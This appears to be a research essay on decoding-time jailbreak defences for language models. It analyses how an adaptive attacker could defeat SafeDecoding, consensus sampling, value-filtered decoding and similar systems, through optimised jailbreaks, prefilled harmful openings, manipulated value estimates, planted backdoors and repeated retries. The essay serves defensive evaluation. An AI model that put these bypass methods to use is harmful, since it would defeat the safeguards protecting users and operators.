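An attacker who runs the decoder can leave out the helper models and sample from the base model alone. No composition rule can prevent this, because composition doesn't change the base model's weights. Composition can therefore protect a hosted service but not a model that people download. Safety training does change the weights, so it remains in a downloaded model, but Chawla and colleagues cite work in which as few as 100 steps of further training on harmless data undid it.

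### A combined system is one model

A composition rule takes the text so far and returns one next-token distribution, just as a single model does. Xu and colleagues describe a jailbreak as a search for the prompt that makes a harmful continuation most likely. An attacker who knows the rule can set up the same search using the combined probabilities, so a defence shouldn't depend on keeping the rule secret.

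Some attacks don't need the combination rule. PAIR rewrites a request in response to the system's answers, so it adapts to any rule when run against the defended system. GCG needs gradients, which an attacker with the weights can compute through a mixture or a product. A hard switch, such as the match ratio in Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD), interrupts the gradients, but AutoDAN's genetic search doesn't use them. An attacker with the weights can also attack decoding speed. In *Adversarial Prompts for Acceptance Collapse in Speculative Decoding* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a short suffix raised the average time per maths answer in ordinary speculative decoding by 62.3%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

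For SafeDecoding, we can work out what an adaptive attacker has to achieve. Let Δ be the base model's margin, meaning the probability it gives a harmful opening token minus the probability it gives a refusal token. Let Δ′ be the same margin under the expert. If Δ is positive and both tokens are candidates, the combined rule ranks the harmful token higher when

Δ + α(Δ′ − Δ) > 0, or equivalently Δ′/Δ > 1 − 1/α

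For an attack to succeed at the default α of 3, the expert's margin must exceed two-thirds of the base model's. A prompt optimised against the base model alone will often fail to meet this condition, because the expert still tends to refuse. An adaptive attacker needs a prompt that works almost as well on the expert. Such a prompt may not be hard to find, since the expert is a lightly retrained copy of the base model.

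### Weaknesses that the models share

A helper is most useful if it fails on different prompts than the base model does. Suppose that 20% of the jailbreaks in a collection work on the base model and 5% work on the helper. Only 1% work on both if the two models fail independently, but 5% do if the helper fails only where the base model does. An adaptive attacker would search for prompts that work on both instead of drawing from a fixed collection.

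Users who can write the start of the model's response have a little of the control that comes with running the decoder. On Llama 3 8B, Fang and colleagues found that attacks supplying a harmful opening of 20 tokens succeeded 78.8% of the time without a defence and more than 80% of the time with SafeDecoding. SafeDecoding's expert model is trained on examples that refuse from the first word, so it shares the base model's weakness to these openings.

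The safety-tuned twin in SafeThinker was trained differently. Half of its safety examples place the refusal after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Used alone, the twin cut the success rate of the same attack to 0.6%. The rate was 7.9% when Fang and colleagues sent every request through the rule that combines the twin with the base model, and 5.5% with the complete system. Including the base model brought back some of its weakness. Against DeepInception, however, the combination did better than the twin alone, with a rate of 0% compared with 6.6%.

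A helper can also depend on the base model more directly. The classifier in value-filtered decoding reads the base model's internal activations, so a prompt that changes those activations changes the classifier's input. Still, it seems possible to detect a jailbreak from the activations even when it works. Wu and colleagues trained simple classifiers to distinguish jailbreaks from plain harmful requests and harmless ones. From the 10th or 11th layer onwards, accuracy stayed above 95% in all four models they tested. The classifiers had seen only GCG jailbreaks in training, but they also did well on a test set that included AutoDAN and DeepInception.

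SafeThinker's classifier also reads the base model's activations, and it often rated requests with harmful openings as harmless. More importantly, neither group tested inputs designed to fool the classifier. Anyone with the weights could use the classifier's score when searching for a jailbreak, so accuracy on existing jailbreaks is weak evidence of how well the classifier would handle such an attack.

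### What an attacker would have to break

DExperts, SafeDecoding, SSD and AlignBeam have no proved limit on harm, so their security depends on the helper model. Sequential Monte Carlo ensembles only approximate a formula, which is as safe as the models it combines. The other three systems have proofs, but their guarantees fail under different conditions.

| Bound | Where it applies | What an attacker would have to do |
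|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding: at least as safe as the base model | Every prompt, if the values are exact and some token always passes | Make the value estimates wrong |
| Anchored Decoding: limited KL divergence from the anchor | Every prompt, for each response | Find a prompt on which the anchor is unsafe, or send many requests |
| Consensus sampling: risk at most R times the mean risk of the s safest models | Every prompt, for each response | Make more than k − s of the k models unsafe on the same prompt, or send many requests |

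Real value estimates are never exact, and an attacker would try to make the errors worse, which is a harsher test than the random noise that Einbinder and colleagues added. If an attacker could move every estimate in the four-token example by up to 0.3 in either direction, the probability of "Sure" could reach 78% under the filter with a threshold of 0.5, compared with 41% under the exponential rule with λ = 10.

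Einbinder and colleagues also simulated errors that push each value towards the wrong side of the threshold. The filter still chose safer tokens than the exponential rule up to an error of about 0.32, but its advantage was smaller than under random errors of the same size. The simulation used invented distributions over 50 tokens, and nobody has measured how far a prompt can move the estimates in a real model.

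The other premise is that at least one sampled token always passes. When none does, the system still uses one of them, so an attacker might look for prompts on which every option is bad. Returning a fixed refusal in that case would be safer but would cause some additional over-refusal.

Anchored Decoding doesn't depend on an estimate of harm, and no prompt can make it exceed its budget. However, much of its measured protection against copying may be easier to weaken than the proof suggests. That protection seems to come largely from the debt the system assigns to prompts that resemble memorised text, and the proof doesn't require any debt. An adaptive test should therefore include prompts that create little debt, because the budget is then the only protection.

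### Planted backdoors and universal jailbreaks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. To get one past consensus sampling, the attacker has to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models, which means two models when k = 3 and s = 2. If the models come from separate developers, the attacker has to compromise two developers, and both models have to misbehave in the same way on the same prompt.

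Kalai and colleagues illustrate the risk of relying on one source with an example from cryptography. The US standards agency NIST adopted the random-number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, which they describe as apparently the most elegant option at the time. Years later, it emerged that the generator contained a backdoor from the National Security Agency.

Jailbreaks are different because the attacker doesn't need access to any developer. Kalai and colleagues point out that some "universal" jailbreaks work on many models, whoever trained them. Suppose a prompt has a 5% chance of working on each of three models. If the failures are independent, the chance that it works on at least two is 0.7%. If the models all fail together, the chance is 5%, and adding more models wouldn't lower it. Kalai and colleagues conclude that the individual models will need better safety training before consensus sampling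 is useful against jailbreaks.

The same reasoning applies to systems with two models. An anchor that another team trained on different data is unlikely to share a backdoor in the base model. SafeDecoding's expert would probably inherit the backdoor because it starts as a copy of the base model, and fine-tuning on a few dozen refusals that never contain the trigger is unlikely to remove it.

### Random settings

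Xu and colleagues thought publishing SafeDecoding might lead to attacks designed to bypass it. To counter these, they proposed studying versions that choose α and the number of corrected tokens at random.

The condition on the two margins suggests that drawing α at random would help only a little. If the system draws α between 2 and 6, an attack succeeds only when the expert's margin exceeds a fraction of the base model's margin, which ranges from half to five-sixths depending on the draw. Draws above 3 stop prompts that only just work at α = 3, but draws below 3 let through some weaker prompts. A prompt that works equally well on both models succeeds at every α. Xu and colleagues also found that attack success hardly changed once α was at least 3 and the correction covered at least two tokens, so random choices above those values would probably make little difference to the published attacks.

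Attackers can also retry. If random settings block a prompt 80% of the time, ten attempts have an 89% chance of at least one success. Randomness also makes it harder to tell from a single answer whether a prompt is improving. This could slow down an automated search, but the attacker can average over repeated requests. Random settings would therefore be more useful to a service that limits repeated attempts.

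Consensus sampling also makes random choices, but its bound doesn't require any setting to be secret. The bound holds on average over the random draws even if the attacker knows the models, s and R.

### Who has tested adaptive attackers

None of the eight systems faced an adaptive attacker in its main tests. For comparison, the last row of the table shows SafeInt, a defence that changes a model's internal activations rather than combining token distributions.

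| System | Tested by | Inputs in the main tests | Adaptive attack and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DExperts | Liu and colleagues | Harmless sentence openings | None |
| SafeDecoding | Xu and colleagues | Fixed prompts from six jailbreaks | None; random settings proposed |
| SSD | Wang and colleagues | Public jailbreak prompts and supplied openings | None |
| AlignBeam | Chawla and colleagues | Single requests of up to 200 tokens | None; declared out of scope |
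| Value-filtered decoding | Einbinder and colleagues | Three safety datasets, random noise in the values | None |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | Chan and colleagues | Tasks with checkable answers | None; no safety test |
| Anchored Decoding | He and colleagues | Excerpts from copyrighted novels | None |
| Consensus sampling | Kalai and colleagues | Synthetic distributions and image generation | None |
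| SafeInt | Wu and colleagues | Six kinds of jailbreak | Two attacks re-optimised, 0% to 6% success |

The closest thing to an adaptive test of SafeDecoding came from work on competing defenses, where the attacker supplied the opening of the response, the part that SafeDecoding corrects. These openings came from a fixed dataset, so the attacker didn't even have to search for them. Low attack success rates on old jailbreaks are therefore also weak evidence of the other systems' safety.

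### How strong SafeInt's test is

SafeInt adjusts the activations in the 12th layer so that the later layers process a jailbreak like a plain harmful request, which the model already tends to refuse. Wu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows about SafeInt and has access to the defended model. They reran GCG and AutoDAN, this time optimising the prompts against Vicuna with SafeInt switched on. This is the right basic design because the search responds to the defence.

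Scored with GPT-4o-mini, neither GCG nor AutoDAN succeeded on any of 50 requests from AdvBench. On 50 from JailbreakBench, GCG succeeded 0% of the time and AutoDAN 6%. Phrase matching gave higher rates on JailbreakBench, at 6% for GCG and 8% for AutoDAN.

Fixed AutoDAN prompts succeeded 2% of the time on AdvBench, while the adaptive ones never succeeded, which raises some doubt about the adaptive search. An attacker who knows more should do at least as well, since they can always reuse the old prompts. The difference is a single response and could be chance, but it gives no sign that the adaptive search found anything new. Wu and colleagues describe no change to what the attacks optimise, so the searches probably kept their usual objectives and didn't directly counteract the shift in activations. SafeInt's training data also came from GCG, which may make GCG attacks easier for it to block.

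The samples are also small. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true rate could still be nearly 6% at 95% confidence, and with three successes it could be about 16%. The test is good evidence that rerunning two standard attacks doesn't defeat SafeInt on Vicuna, but much weaker evidence that SafeInt would withstand an attacker who studies it and writes a new attack.

### What a convincing test would contain

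A test of a composition rule should report results separately for attackers who can only send requests and attackers who have all the weights. If the service lets users supply the opening of the model's response, the test should include attacks that do this. The attacker should optimise against the complete system, including its classifiers, switches and fallbacks, and should be free to change the attack's objective to suit the rule.

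The researchers also have to show that the search works. The same search, with the same amount of computing, should succeed against the undefended base model and preferably against the helper alone. If it breaks each model separately but not the combination, the combination probably adds some protection. If it can't break the helper at all, an operator might do better to let the helper write the whole response. The test should also keep the old, fixed prompts, so that the adaptive success rate can't come out lower than the fixed one.

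Attack success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts would be more informative than a single rate, particularly for systems with random settings or a budget that resets. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 1% takes about 300 requests without a success. The responses should be full length, and a judge checked against human labels should grade them. Over-refusal and speed have to be measured with the same settings as attack success.

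For a system with a proved bound, I would want attacks to test the assumption behind the bound as well as the outcome. For value-filtered decoding, this means measuring how far adaptive prompts move the estimates away from the actual share of safe completions. For Anchored Decoding, it means attacking the anchor alone, and for consensus sampling, counting how many models fail on the same prompt. Operators who choose other models could also use these measurements to see which part of the system needs to be stronger.
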